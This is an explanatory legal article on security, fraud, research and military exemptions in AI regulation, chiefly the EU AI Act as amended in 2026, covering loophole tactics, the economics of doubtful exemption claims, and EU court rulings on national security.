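# Exemptions for security, fraud, research and military uses in AI regulation

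## What an exemption removes and what it leaves in place

Laws on artificial intelligence and personal data place duties on people who build or use certain systems. Most of these duties are meant to identify how a system could cause harm before it does, or to reveal the harm afterwards. Nearly all such laws also contain exemptions, or carve-outs, which free some uses from some or all of the duties. These usually cover intelligence work, defence, policing, fraud detection, cybersecurity and scientific research.

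The reasons for these exemptions vary. A spy agency that had to enter its tools in a public database would reveal them to its targets. A fraudster who learned how a bank's detection system works could evade it. Researchers expose few people to their work before they release it. The European Union also has a constitutional reason to exempt national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state.

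An exemption applies only under the law that grants it. A system outside the EU's AI Act can still fall under data protection law or banking supervision, so "exempt" means little without specifying which duty was removed and under which law. Five bodies of rules matter most here.

| Law | Whom it binds | What brings a system under it | An exemption in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Those who supply or use AI systems in the EU | The purpose for which the supplier intends the system | Military, defence and national security uses |
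| GDPR, the EU's general data protection law (in application since 2018) | Organisations that process personal data | Data about identifiable people | Police work, which has its own directive |
| Colorado's AI law (2024, since amended) | Companies that build or use AI for decisions on work, credit, housing and the like | A role in such a "consequential decision" | Anti-fraud and cybersecurity software |
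| US federal rules for agencies | Federal agencies | Uses with a high impact on rights or safety | National security systems |
| Bank supervision | Banks | Reliance on a model in the bank's business | Lighter scrutiny of less important models |

These rules differ in legal force. The AI Act, the GDPR and the Colorado law are legislation and carry penalties. The US federal rules are memoranda from the White House budget office to agencies, and bank supervisors work largely through guidance and examinations.

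### The controls, in the order in which they act

The AI Act has the longest list of risk controls, so it is a useful guide here. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and begin well before anyone uses them.

The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and supplies it, must first run a risk management process that covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. It must also examine the training data for bias, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. The provider does this check itself for most high-risk uses on the Act's list, but an outside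 body must take part for biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Finally, the provider signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.

The next duties apply to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator. Employers must tell workers about systems that will affect them at work.

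The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and give them the authority to override or stop it. The deployer must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. For remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

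The deployer must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

These controls depend on one another. An investigator can reconstruct a wrongful match only if the provider built logging into the system and someone kept the logs. The person who oversees the system needs to know its error rate, which comes from the provider's tests. So exempting the provider can weaken the deployer's safeguards even where the deployer's own duties still apply.

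### Three forms of exemption

The broadest form of exemption is the scope exclusion, which puts a use outside the whole law. The AI Act has one for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and another for systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". A third covers what the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes as research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market, though the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. Even the Act's outright bans do not apply to an excluded use.

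A classification exception is narrower because the system leaves the strictly regulated class but stays under the law. The AI Act provides two routes, which leave very different records. The first applies to systems that are not on the high-risk list. The list, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces, covers credit scoring but not AI that detects financial fraud, and remote biometric identification but not one-to-one identity checks. A provider whose system is left out in this way need not register it or justify its class to anyone in advance.

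The other route is for systems that are on the list but, in the provider's view, pose no significant risk. The provider can rely on it where the system

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of finished human work;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

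A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. A provider that does use it must write down its reasoning before release, show it to regulators on request, and register the system. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

Partial exemptions remove a single duty. Police and border authorities don't need a second person to confirm a biometric match if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In an emergency that threatens public security or life, a market surveillance authority may allow a system to be used before its conformity assessment is complete. Some partial exemptions remove very little in practice. A bank that supplies a high-risk system can satisfy most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules of financial services law, but it must still have a risk management system, monitor the system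 after release and report serious incidents. Financial services law already requires much of the same work, so the exemption mainly saves the bank from duplicating it.

### Purpose, organisation, technology

Lawmakers need some test to mark out what they exempt, and they have mostly used three.

Purpose is the AI Act's main test. Its military and national security exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a private contractor and may not cover a defence ministry's recruitment software. The type of organisation matters more in US federal practice, where the rules for agencies do not apply to private companies. Colorado's original 2024 statute drew on the third test, technology, by listing kinds of software, including anti-fraud and cybersecurity tools.

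Many rules combine a technical test with a test of purpose. The AI Act's exemption for identity checks requires that a system compare one face with one stored face, and that its sole purpose be to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

Some of the tests are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether an organisation is a police force, and an engineer can usually tell whether software compares one face with another or with a million. Purpose is harder to check because it can change without any change to the code, and the best evidence of it is often in documents that the interested party wrote.

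### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems come next, followed by limited-risk systems, which mainly carry transparency duties, and then everything else.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be classed as high-risk if its use is on the Annex III list, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Most disputes over security and fraud concern that list.

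For the Annex III list, a system's risk class depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives providers a good deal of control over the class of their own products, and so over which duties apply. However, a customer who takes a system outside the high-risk class and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documents and technical access, but does not have to if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer could then have to apply the full set of controls without the information needed to do so.

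### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the high-risk duties do not yet apply because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The guidelines on high-risk classification were also late. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, still described them as a draft after the regulation was published on 24 July.

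The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its operative text, which leads to this calendar:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope exclusions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
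| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows the deadline moving from August 2027 to August 2028. The deadline is 31 December 2030 for AI components already in service in the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing, under the transitional article reprinted in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

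In December 2026, a company whose system falls outside the high-risk class gains no advantage yet, because competitors with high-risk systems do not have to meet the requirements for that class either. The bans and data protection law already apply to both.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The bans still apply to them. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union extends the exemption to whole product lines. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays the same. A face-recognition product first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale to private customers in 2031 without ever having gone through the Act's conformity assessment.

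How long that lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's preamble equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A small security patch would probably not qualify, but a newly trained matching model might well, and vendors of recognition software have commercial reasons to retrain. The rule thus gives providers a reason to keep an old design even if a newer version would make fewer mistakes.

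### One program, five users

Suppose a company sells one face-matching engine in separate packages, each with its own documentation. Five organisations use it.

An intelligence service buys the police package to find people who threaten national security. The AI Act's preamble, reprinted by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, expressly excludes systems sold for civilian or police purposes when someone uses them for national security. The service may still benefit from tests the seller ran for its police customers, but the Act no longer requires logging, human oversight or incident reporting during use. Whatever replaces those duties has to come from national law, an internal directive, a contract or an oversight body.

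When police search recorded camera footage for a suspect, this is remote biometric identification and therefore high-risk, with some partial exemptions. Live searches in public places fall under one of the nine bans, which has narrow exceptions.

A bank compares a new customer's selfie with their passport photo to stop people from opening accounts under stolen names. This is a one-to-one check, so it is not on the high-risk list. That result does not depend on the separate exception for financial fraud. Searching a file of known fraudsters for a match to the same selfie would not be a one-to-one check and would be harder to classify.

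A shop runs the engine on its entrance camera to spot people it has caught stealing before. This too is remote biometric identification, and the shop has no exemption. The ban on live searches does not apply, because it covers only law enforcement by the authorities or on their behalf. The system is on the high-risk list, but being listed does not make it lawful. The GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and the shop may have no lawful basis for the system.

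If a university laboratory develops its own version of the engine to study why face matching fails, and uses it for nothing else, the AI Act does not apply to that version. An ordinary commercial copy would less clearly be covered by the exclusion, because it was not developed specifically for research.

The table shows the position once the high-risk duties apply, for systems that the date exemption does not cover.

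| Control | Intelligence service | Police | Bank | Shop | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk management and testing before release | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logs and human oversight | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second person confirms a match | No | Yes, unless law waives it | No | Yes | No |
| Fundamental rights assessment | No | Yes | No | No | No |
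| Registration | No | Yes, in a non-public section | No | Yes, by the provider | No |
| Serious-incident reports | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Data protection law | National rules | Police directive | GDPR | GDPR | GDPR, with research provisions |

The columns for the bank and the university are almost the same, but for different reasons. The bank remains under the Act, and a new use of its software could bring back the high-risk duties. It also answers to its banking supervisor. The university is outside the Act only while research is the sole purpose. If it used the engine to watch for cheating in exams, it would be running a high-risk system, because monitoring students during tests is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

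The installation date also affects when a system must comply. If the police and the shop both installed their systems before 2 December 2027 and have not changed their designs since, the police system would have to comply by 2 August 2030, while the shop's system would have no deadline.

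## When an exemption becomes a loophole

Lawyers have no agreed definition of a loophole. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) starts its definition from vagueness or ambiguity in a rule, but that leaves out exemptions that are clear but too wide. A stricter definition works better here: an exemption is a loophole to the extent that it exempts uses that its stated reason does not cover.

A law might require tests and an appeal procedure for any AI that decides on welfare payments, but exempt "any system used to detect fraud" because lawmakers fear that disclosure would teach fraudsters how to escape detection. A welfare agency could then be in one of four positions.

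| What the agency does | Does the exemption's wording cover it? | Does the reason cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs software that spots forged payslips | Yes | Yes | Deliberate exemption |
| Runs one system that spots forged payslips and also sets the size of payments | Yes | Only the first task | Loophole |
| Runs software that only sets payments, and calls it fraud detection | No | No | Law-breaking |
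| Uses AI to hand out food vouchers, which the lawmakers never thought of | No exemption is involved | No exemption is involved | Unforeseen gap |

A court's interpretation of an exemption can change how a case is classified. If judges decided that "used to detect fraud" meant "used only to detect fraud", the agency with the combined system would be breaking the law. The AI Act's national security exclusion already includes such a limit through the word "exclusively".

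### How much each reason justifies

The reason for an exemption is an argument, and its premises often support less than the exemption grants.

The secrecy argument for exempting intelligence tools assumes that adversaries would gain from knowing how a tool works, that the legal duties would reveal this, and that no version of those duties could keep it confidential. The first assumption is often true. The second is true of public registration, but testing for bias or keeping logs doesn't make anything public. The third is false as a general claim, since the AI Act provides a non-public section of its database for police systems. The need for secrecy is therefore a better argument for review by a few inspectors with security clearance than for no review. Each extra inspector could leak information, but that only justifies keeping the group small.

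The AI Act excludes uses that really belong to national security because the EU has no power to regulate them, however dangerous the systems are. This limit on the EU's powers gives a national parliament no reason to leave those uses uncontrolled. It also doesn't exempt uses that a government merely calls national security.

Whether disclosure helps fraudsters depends on what they learn and when. If a bank flags transfers above €9,000, a thief who knows this will send €8,900. But a thief can't use the share of flagged customers who turned out to be innocent. Explaining a decision to one customer after an investigation has ended is also fairly safe, although a gang with many accounts might piece together the rules from many explanations. The risk of tipping off fraudsters is therefore a reason to withhold thresholds and delay notice, but not to skip the tests that measure the error rate.

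An exemption meant to avoid duplicate rules is justified only if another law already requires the same thing at least as strictly, which is relatively easy to check. The 2026 amendments added this condition to the AI Act. In the text that Osborne Clarke sets out, a new provision allows limits on some duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, if product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission, rather than the manufacturer, decides where the limits apply. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, duties and conditions, and the European Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

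Freedom of research is a good reason to exempt experiments that affect only the people running them, but a much weaker one once they affect outsiders. The AI Act's exclusion for work before release therefore does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Four ways an exemption can spread

The simplest way to turn an exemption into a loophole is to relabel a system's purpose. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two cases. Spain introduced a program called BOSCO in 2017 to decide who receives vouchers towards electricity bills. When the civil society group Civio asked for the source code in 2018, the government refused on grounds of national security. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia's government gave the same reason when the country's equality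 commissioner asked to see the algorithm behind its social benefits.

Help with an electricity bill has little to do with counter-terrorism, so the stated reason plainly did not cover the use. But both disputes were about disclosure under laws older than the AI Act, and neither government escaped the Act's duties. The cases show that governments do invoke security grounds, and that in Spain it took about seven years to overturn the claim. Prabu and Wisniak describe the Act's national security exclusion as in effect "a free pass". That is too strong as a reading of the text, which limits the exclusion with the word "exclusively", though the limit will be hard to enforce against an agency whose files are secret.

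A provider can also split a system into parts. Suppose one program extracts facts from job applications, a second scores them, and a third sorts the scores into a list for the recruiter. The first and third seem to perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but together the three programs largely determine who gets an interview.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this tactic. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft treats the parts as one system if they have a combined purpose or their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A part can be treated separately only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Another firm, Arthur Cox, points out that the same approach covers AI agents that coordinate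 with one another. This is the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

A customer may be able to use an exempt system for a regulated task without the provider doing anything. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to rank job applicants. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a customer who does use it that way may take on the provider's duties, so the controls formally apply to the new use. But a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot may not know that the employer now needs a conformity assessment, and a regulator is unlikely to find out.

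The remaining way to exploit an exemption is to move the work to an exempt body. The AI Act leaves less room for this than a law that exempts whole organisations, because its exemptions depend on purpose. Several of the Act's high-risk uses also cover private firms that act "on behalf of" public authorities. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, this closes the obvious outsourcing loophole.

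One exemption in the EU AI Act depends on which body uses the AI. The Act does not apply to foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided their country adequately protects fundamental rights. A European police force could therefore receive a list of suspects produced by a system that was never tested under the Act.

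### The avoision taxonomy

Conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose is sometimes called "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". The legal scholar Leo Katz examined it in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*, and Kirkus Reviews describes his subject as acts "hovering in the limbo" between avoidance and evasion.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied the idea to the AI Act. Like computer security testers, they looked for weaknesses that others might exploit. They included a tactic only if it complied with the letter of the Act, went against its intent in some way, and made economic sense for a firm. They took the intent mainly from the Act's preamble, and supported the tactics with current observations or similar episodes under other laws. They sorted the tactics into three tiers, according to what the firm tries to escape.

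| Tier | What the firm gains | Examples under the AI Act | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not apply | Put a person between the AI and the decision; run the AI abroad and send only that person's conclusion into the EU | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops that EU law did not count as genetically modified |
| Exemptions | Some or all duties disappear | Present product development as research; call a model open source but withhold what others need to use it | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
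| Categories | Lighter duties apply | Market an education system as general-purpose; choose benchmarks that make a model look weak; state a narrow purpose so that customers become the provider | Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck |

The taxonomy is a list of hypotheses. The Act was still new, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under it. They also warn that court rulings could make some of the tactics implausible.

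Some of the paper's examples look weak. The Act's definition of an AI system includes recommendations among the outputs it covers, so a firm may not escape the Act by having a person act on the AI's advice. The paper also cites American companies and institutions that relied on a research defence in patent cases, but they lost, so their conduct was not lawful, as the paper itself requires. Secret commercial research may not defeat the purpose of the research exemption, because the preamble mentions supporting innovation and the Act does not require anyone to publish.

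Yew and colleagues mostly propose clearer rules, such as having lawmakers confirm that adding a human or a layer of ordinary software does not take a system outside the Act, and using technical standards to define what counts as open source. They also suggest independent risk assessments instead of self-assessment. Progress on standards has been slow. The European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), counted one published harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026, on quality management.

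### The limits of better drafting

Katz doubts that clearer rules can do much about loopholes. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues against what he calls the "mismatch theory", the idea that loopholes exist because nobody can write a rule whose wording exactly fits its purpose. His essay *A Theory of Loopholes* compares legal rules to voting rules, under which whoever controls the agenda can often steer the result without cheating.

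Katz and Sandroni (2022) proved this formally in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*. They model the law as a function that picks out the legal options from those a person has. People can manipulate such a law if adding or removing other options makes an illegal option legal. The law is immune to both kinds of manipulation only if it ranks every conceivable option on a single list and always permits the highest-ranked ones available.

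The defence of duress illustrates the argument that no reasonable law ranks all options on a single list. Suppose criminals threaten a man with severe pain unless he helps them rob a bank. The law lets him help or endure the pain. If they threaten only to destroy his manuscript, he must refuse to help. If he has to choose between the pain and losing the manuscript, which affect nobody else, the law leaves the choice to him. No single list can rank helping with the robbery equal to the pain, and the pain equal to losing the manuscript, while ranking helping with the robbery below losing the manuscript.

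Adding a human reviewer to an AI system loosely resembles manipulating the law by adding an option. The reviewer's power to overrule the system gives its user an extra option, which may help the system qualify for a more lightly regulated class even if the reviewer never overrules anything. The AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring "proper" human review in one of its exceptions. Katz and Sandroni expect such anti-evasion rules to have only limited success.

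The theorem cannot show that a particular exemption is a loophole, or how often people exploit loopholes. But if every reasonable legal system has workarounds, finding one in an exemption is weak evidence that lawmakers drafted it badly.

### When a doubtful claim pays

Whether a firm tries to use an exemption depends partly on money. Let C be the compliance cost that the exemption saves, p the chance that an authority challenges the claim and wins, and F the penalty. In the simplest model, the claim pays when

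C > p × F.

Suppose compliance costs €300,000 and the penalty is €5 million. A firm gains on average by claiming the exemption if it expects the chance of being penalised to be below 6% (300,000 ÷ 5,000,000).

These numbers are illustrative, but the cost is plausible, because Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems. They compare this with the Act's top fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which applies to banned practices. For breaches of a provider's high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small and medium-sized firms the lower, so a smaller firm's maximum fine can be far lower.

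| Who makes the claim | Highest possible fine | Break-even chance if compliance costs €300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | 1% |
| Small company with a turnover of €10 million | €300,000 | 100% |
| Public body in a country that does not fine public bodies | None | None: the claim always pays |

The last row is a real possibility, because each member state decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies.

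The Act is also lenient towards one kind of wrong claim. If a provider wrongly decides that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, the regulator first orders it to comply. A fine follows if the provider misses the deadline, or if the regulator establishes that it misclassified the system in order to avoid the rules. A provider that complies on time therefore pays C after all, and pays F only if the regulator proves that motive. If q is the chance of proving it, the claim pays when

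C > p × (C + q × F).

With q at 10% and the original cost and penalty, the break-even chance of detection rises from 6% to 37.5%. If regulators can never prove the motive, the claim makes financial sense whenever it might escape notice, because the worst outcome is having to comply late.

The model leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and orders to withdraw a product, all of which make a failed claim more expensive. It also leaves out the time an exemption saves, which may matter more to a start-up than the money, and the pressure on a firm whose competitors already claim it. Nobody yet knows p, because the high-risk duties have not begun to apply. The firm does not count the harm to people whom an untested system treats wrongly unless they sue.

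### Evidence that would settle the question

A financial motive does not prove that an exemption is a loophole. The most direct evidence would come from someone with access to a sample of exempt systems, who could check each one against the reason lawmakers gave for the exemption. If nineteen out of twenty national security tools are used to look for spies and terrorists, the exemption is working as intended and a court can deal with the twentieth. If half of them are used to rank benefit claimants, the exemption is a loophole if its wording covers that use, and nobody is enforcing the law if it does not.

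Changes over time could also be revealing. If sellers of recruitment software start calling it "preparatory" in late 2027 without changing the code, the approaching deadline would be the likely explanation. Researchers could show this only if they had kept copies of the earlier sales material.

Comparing countries would help test the reasons given for exemptions. If one country's inspectors review intelligence tools for years without a leak, the need for secrecy is a poor reason for another country to have no review at all.

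A rise in exemption claims would do little to show that an exemption has become a loophole, because it might only mean that more people were building the systems it covers. Harm from an exempt system doesn't show this either, because lawmakers may have meant to exempt that system. In that case, the objection is to their policy.

Court rulings such as the Spanish one are strong evidence about a single case, but we can learn little from them about how common the problem is, because cases reach court only when somebody knows enough to sue. The annual reports on fines and litigation that member states must send to the Commission will have a similar bias.

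Registration gives a better starting point, because researchers will at least be able to count the listed systems that providers exempt as low-risk. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union calls this record "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". There is no such record for unlisted and excluded systems, so nobody can work out how many claims that a system is unlisted or excluded are unjustified, as a share of the total.

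## National security and its border with public security

The wording of Article 2(3) and the meaning of "national security" determine whether a claim to the AI Act's national security exclusion is justified. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not paragraph 3. *Article 2 Scope*, from the compliance firm Holistic AI, reprints the text now in force.

### Article 2(3), clause by clause

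Under the first of its three subparagraphs, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' competences over national security, whatever kind of entity a state entrusts with the work. The exclusion of areas outside Union law would hold even if the Act did not state it, because a regulation cannot enlarge the powers that the treaties give the EU.

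The second subparagraph, which matters more in practice, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an ordinary commercial product can become exempt when an intelligence service starts to use it, "with or without modification". The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion for systems with mixed uses.

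The subparagraph ends with the words "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Unlike the first subparagraph, it does not require a state to have entrusted the entity with the task. Read literally, the clause might cover an electricity company that decided on its own to screen its staff for foreign agents. The reason for the exclusion would not apply to that company, because the EU treaties protect the responsibility of states. This reading would create a loophole, though a court could close it by requiring some link to a state.

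The third subparagraph exempts systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for the same purposes. The Act normally applies to foreign providers if their systems' output is used in the EU. Without this exemption, an American contractor that runs a model in Virginia and sends a European intelligence service a list of suspected spies would have to comply with the Act.

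The European Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added an exclusion for national security in its 2022 negotiating position, but the European Parliament's 2023 position did not include one. The governments got most of what they wanted in the final negotiations. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the wording to a proposed regulation on the privacy of communications. The governments had tried to add an almost identical clause to that regulation in 2021, in response to a defeat at the EU Court of Justice the year before.

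### What the Court means by national security

That defeat was *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group that had challenged its government. French and Belgian laws required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, including who contacted whom, when and from where. The governments defended the laws partly as protection against terrorism. Statewatch's *CJEU cases 511/18, 512/18 and 520/18* (2020) reproduces the judgment of 6 October 2020.

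The Court defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The main example is activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

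This definition does not separate national security from public security, because EU law describes public security in very similar terms. Vogiatzoglou points out that an EU regulation on the flow of non-personal data describes a threat to public security as a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the working of its institutions or the survival of the population. EU law also regulates terrorism and cyberattacks, so the subject of an investigation does not determine whether it concerns national or public security.

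The Court distinguished national security from public security by the threat involved. A threat to national security differs in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime. It must also be genuine and either present or foreseeable.

In the 2022 Irish case *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a man convicted of murder had challenged the use of his phone records. The Commission suggested that the Court could treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court refused, because that would have created a new category between national and public security. Investigating even a particularly serious murder is therefore a matter of public security.

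The line is much harder to apply over time. Suppose an agency buys a model in March to find the members of a group that plans to attack parliament. Police arrest the group in June, but the agency keeps the model running in case another one forms. At some point a foreseeable threat has become a general one, but nobody can say when. Vogiatzoglou adds that a provider certainly can't make this judgment when it puts the system on the market.

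The Court dealt with the same difficulty in its data retention rulings. A government facing a serious threat may order companies to keep everyone's records, but only for a limited period. It may renew the order if the threat persists, and a court or an independent body must be able to review the order. Article 2(3) does not require a time limit or this kind of review.

### Duties on private companies

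In a companion case before the Court, brought by the campaign group Privacy International, several governments, including the United Kingdom's, argued that the work of intelligence agencies was an essential state function and their sole responsibility. According to National Law Review's *CJEU restricts indiscriminate access to electronic communications*, they concluded that the EU's directive on the privacy of communications did not apply to laws that safeguard national security.

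The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that a national security aim by itself "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Whether EU law applied depended on who had to process the data. If a law obliges a phone company to keep records or hand them over, EU law applies to that obligation. If a state agency intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on the company, the agency is subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's data protection directive for police may also apply if the purpose is to fight crime.

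The judgment also dealt with French rules that allowed the authorities to make companies run automated analysis of their customers' traffic data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this during a serious threat to national security, subject to review and several other conditions. The criteria had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities had to re-examine them regularly. A person had to check each match before anyone took action against the customer.

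These conditions resemble the AI Act's duties on testing and human oversight. The Court imposed them on a counter-terrorism system nearly four years before the Act became law, which makes it harder to argue that security work is incompatible with such controls.

### Whether Article 2(3) contradicts the case law

Vogiatzoglou writes that the Court of Justice's case law would "arguably" override the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The Court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do, whereas Article 2(3) covers every type of entity. In her view, the case law would prevail because it is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation.

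The governments usually reply by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which is also primary law and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". But the Court considered this article in 2020 and still ruled against them, so citing it again adds little to their case.

They have a better reply in the text of the directive that the Court was interpreting, which lets member states restrict the confidentiality of communications for reasons of national security and sets conditions for doing so. The Court reasoned that these conditions would be pointless if the restrictions fell outside the directive. The AI Act contains no similar provision, so the reasoning does not automatically apply to it.

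EU lawmakers can also regulate less than the treaties allow. The AI Act's preamble suggests they chose to do so here, because it justifies the exclusion partly by the treaty and partly by the operational needs of national security work. If the exclusion is a policy choice, the Court's rulings on how far EU law can reach do not invalidate it.

The second reply seems stronger than the objection. A challenge to a particular use would be more likely to succeed than a challenge to Article 2(3) as a whole. The Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, and it would presumably apply its own definition of national security to the Act. A government that used the exclusion for burglary or routine border checks would then lose because its purpose was not national security. Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups fear governments will stretch the exclusion to cover border checks.

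### Why the GDPR still binds many excluded systems

The GDPR's own exclusion is narrower. Article 2(2) exempts the processing of personal data "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the preamble gives national security as an example. It does not contain the AI Act's wording that extends the exclusion to any type of entity. According to its text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two articles that permit some extra uses of personal data.

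The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's national security exclusion narrowly. In 2021, in a case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, it held that the exclusion covers only activities of state authorities that are intended to safeguard national security or belong in the same category. In 2024 it held that the GDPR applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee that had published the name of a police officer who testified. The committee had argued that it was exempt because it was investigating the country's domestic intelligence service, but the Court held that investigating a security service is not the same as safeguarding national security.

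An intelligence service might obtain photographs from an online platform and hire a company to search them for a suspect's face. If national security is the only purpose, the AI Act does not apply to the search, whoever runs it. The GDPR exempts the service's own analysis, but the platform still needs a legal basis for handing over the photographs. The company probably cannot use the exemption because it is not a state authority, although neither ruling involved a contractor.

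Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law also covers the agency's analysis of data that a company or police force originally collected. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's distinction, under which EU law would govern the handover, but national law would govern the agency's later work.

Where the GDPR does apply, Article 23 still allows member states to restrict certain rights and duties to safeguard national security, defence, public security and other important interests. A restriction must be based in legislation, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The legislation must also specify, where relevant, the purposes, the kinds of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse.

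| A law under Article 23 can restrict | It cannot remove |
|---|---|
| The right to know about the processing and to see one's data | The need for a legal basis |
| The rights to correction, erasure and objection | The duty to keep data secure |
| Protection against purely automated decisions | The impact assessment for high-risk processing |
| The duty to tell people about a data breach | Supervision by the data protection authority |

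In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court applied this article to companies that host websites or provide internet access. It held that a law could not require them to keep personal data on all their users indiscriminately.

The GDPR covers only some of what the AI Act would have required. An impact assessment might reveal that a face-matching system often picks out the wrong people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. But it does not require a developer to test a model against thresholds set in advance or to build in automatic logging. It also does not apply to a system that processes no personal data, such as one that predicts failures in a power grid.

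### The Council of Europe's convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI that also has a national security exemption. A state that joins need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

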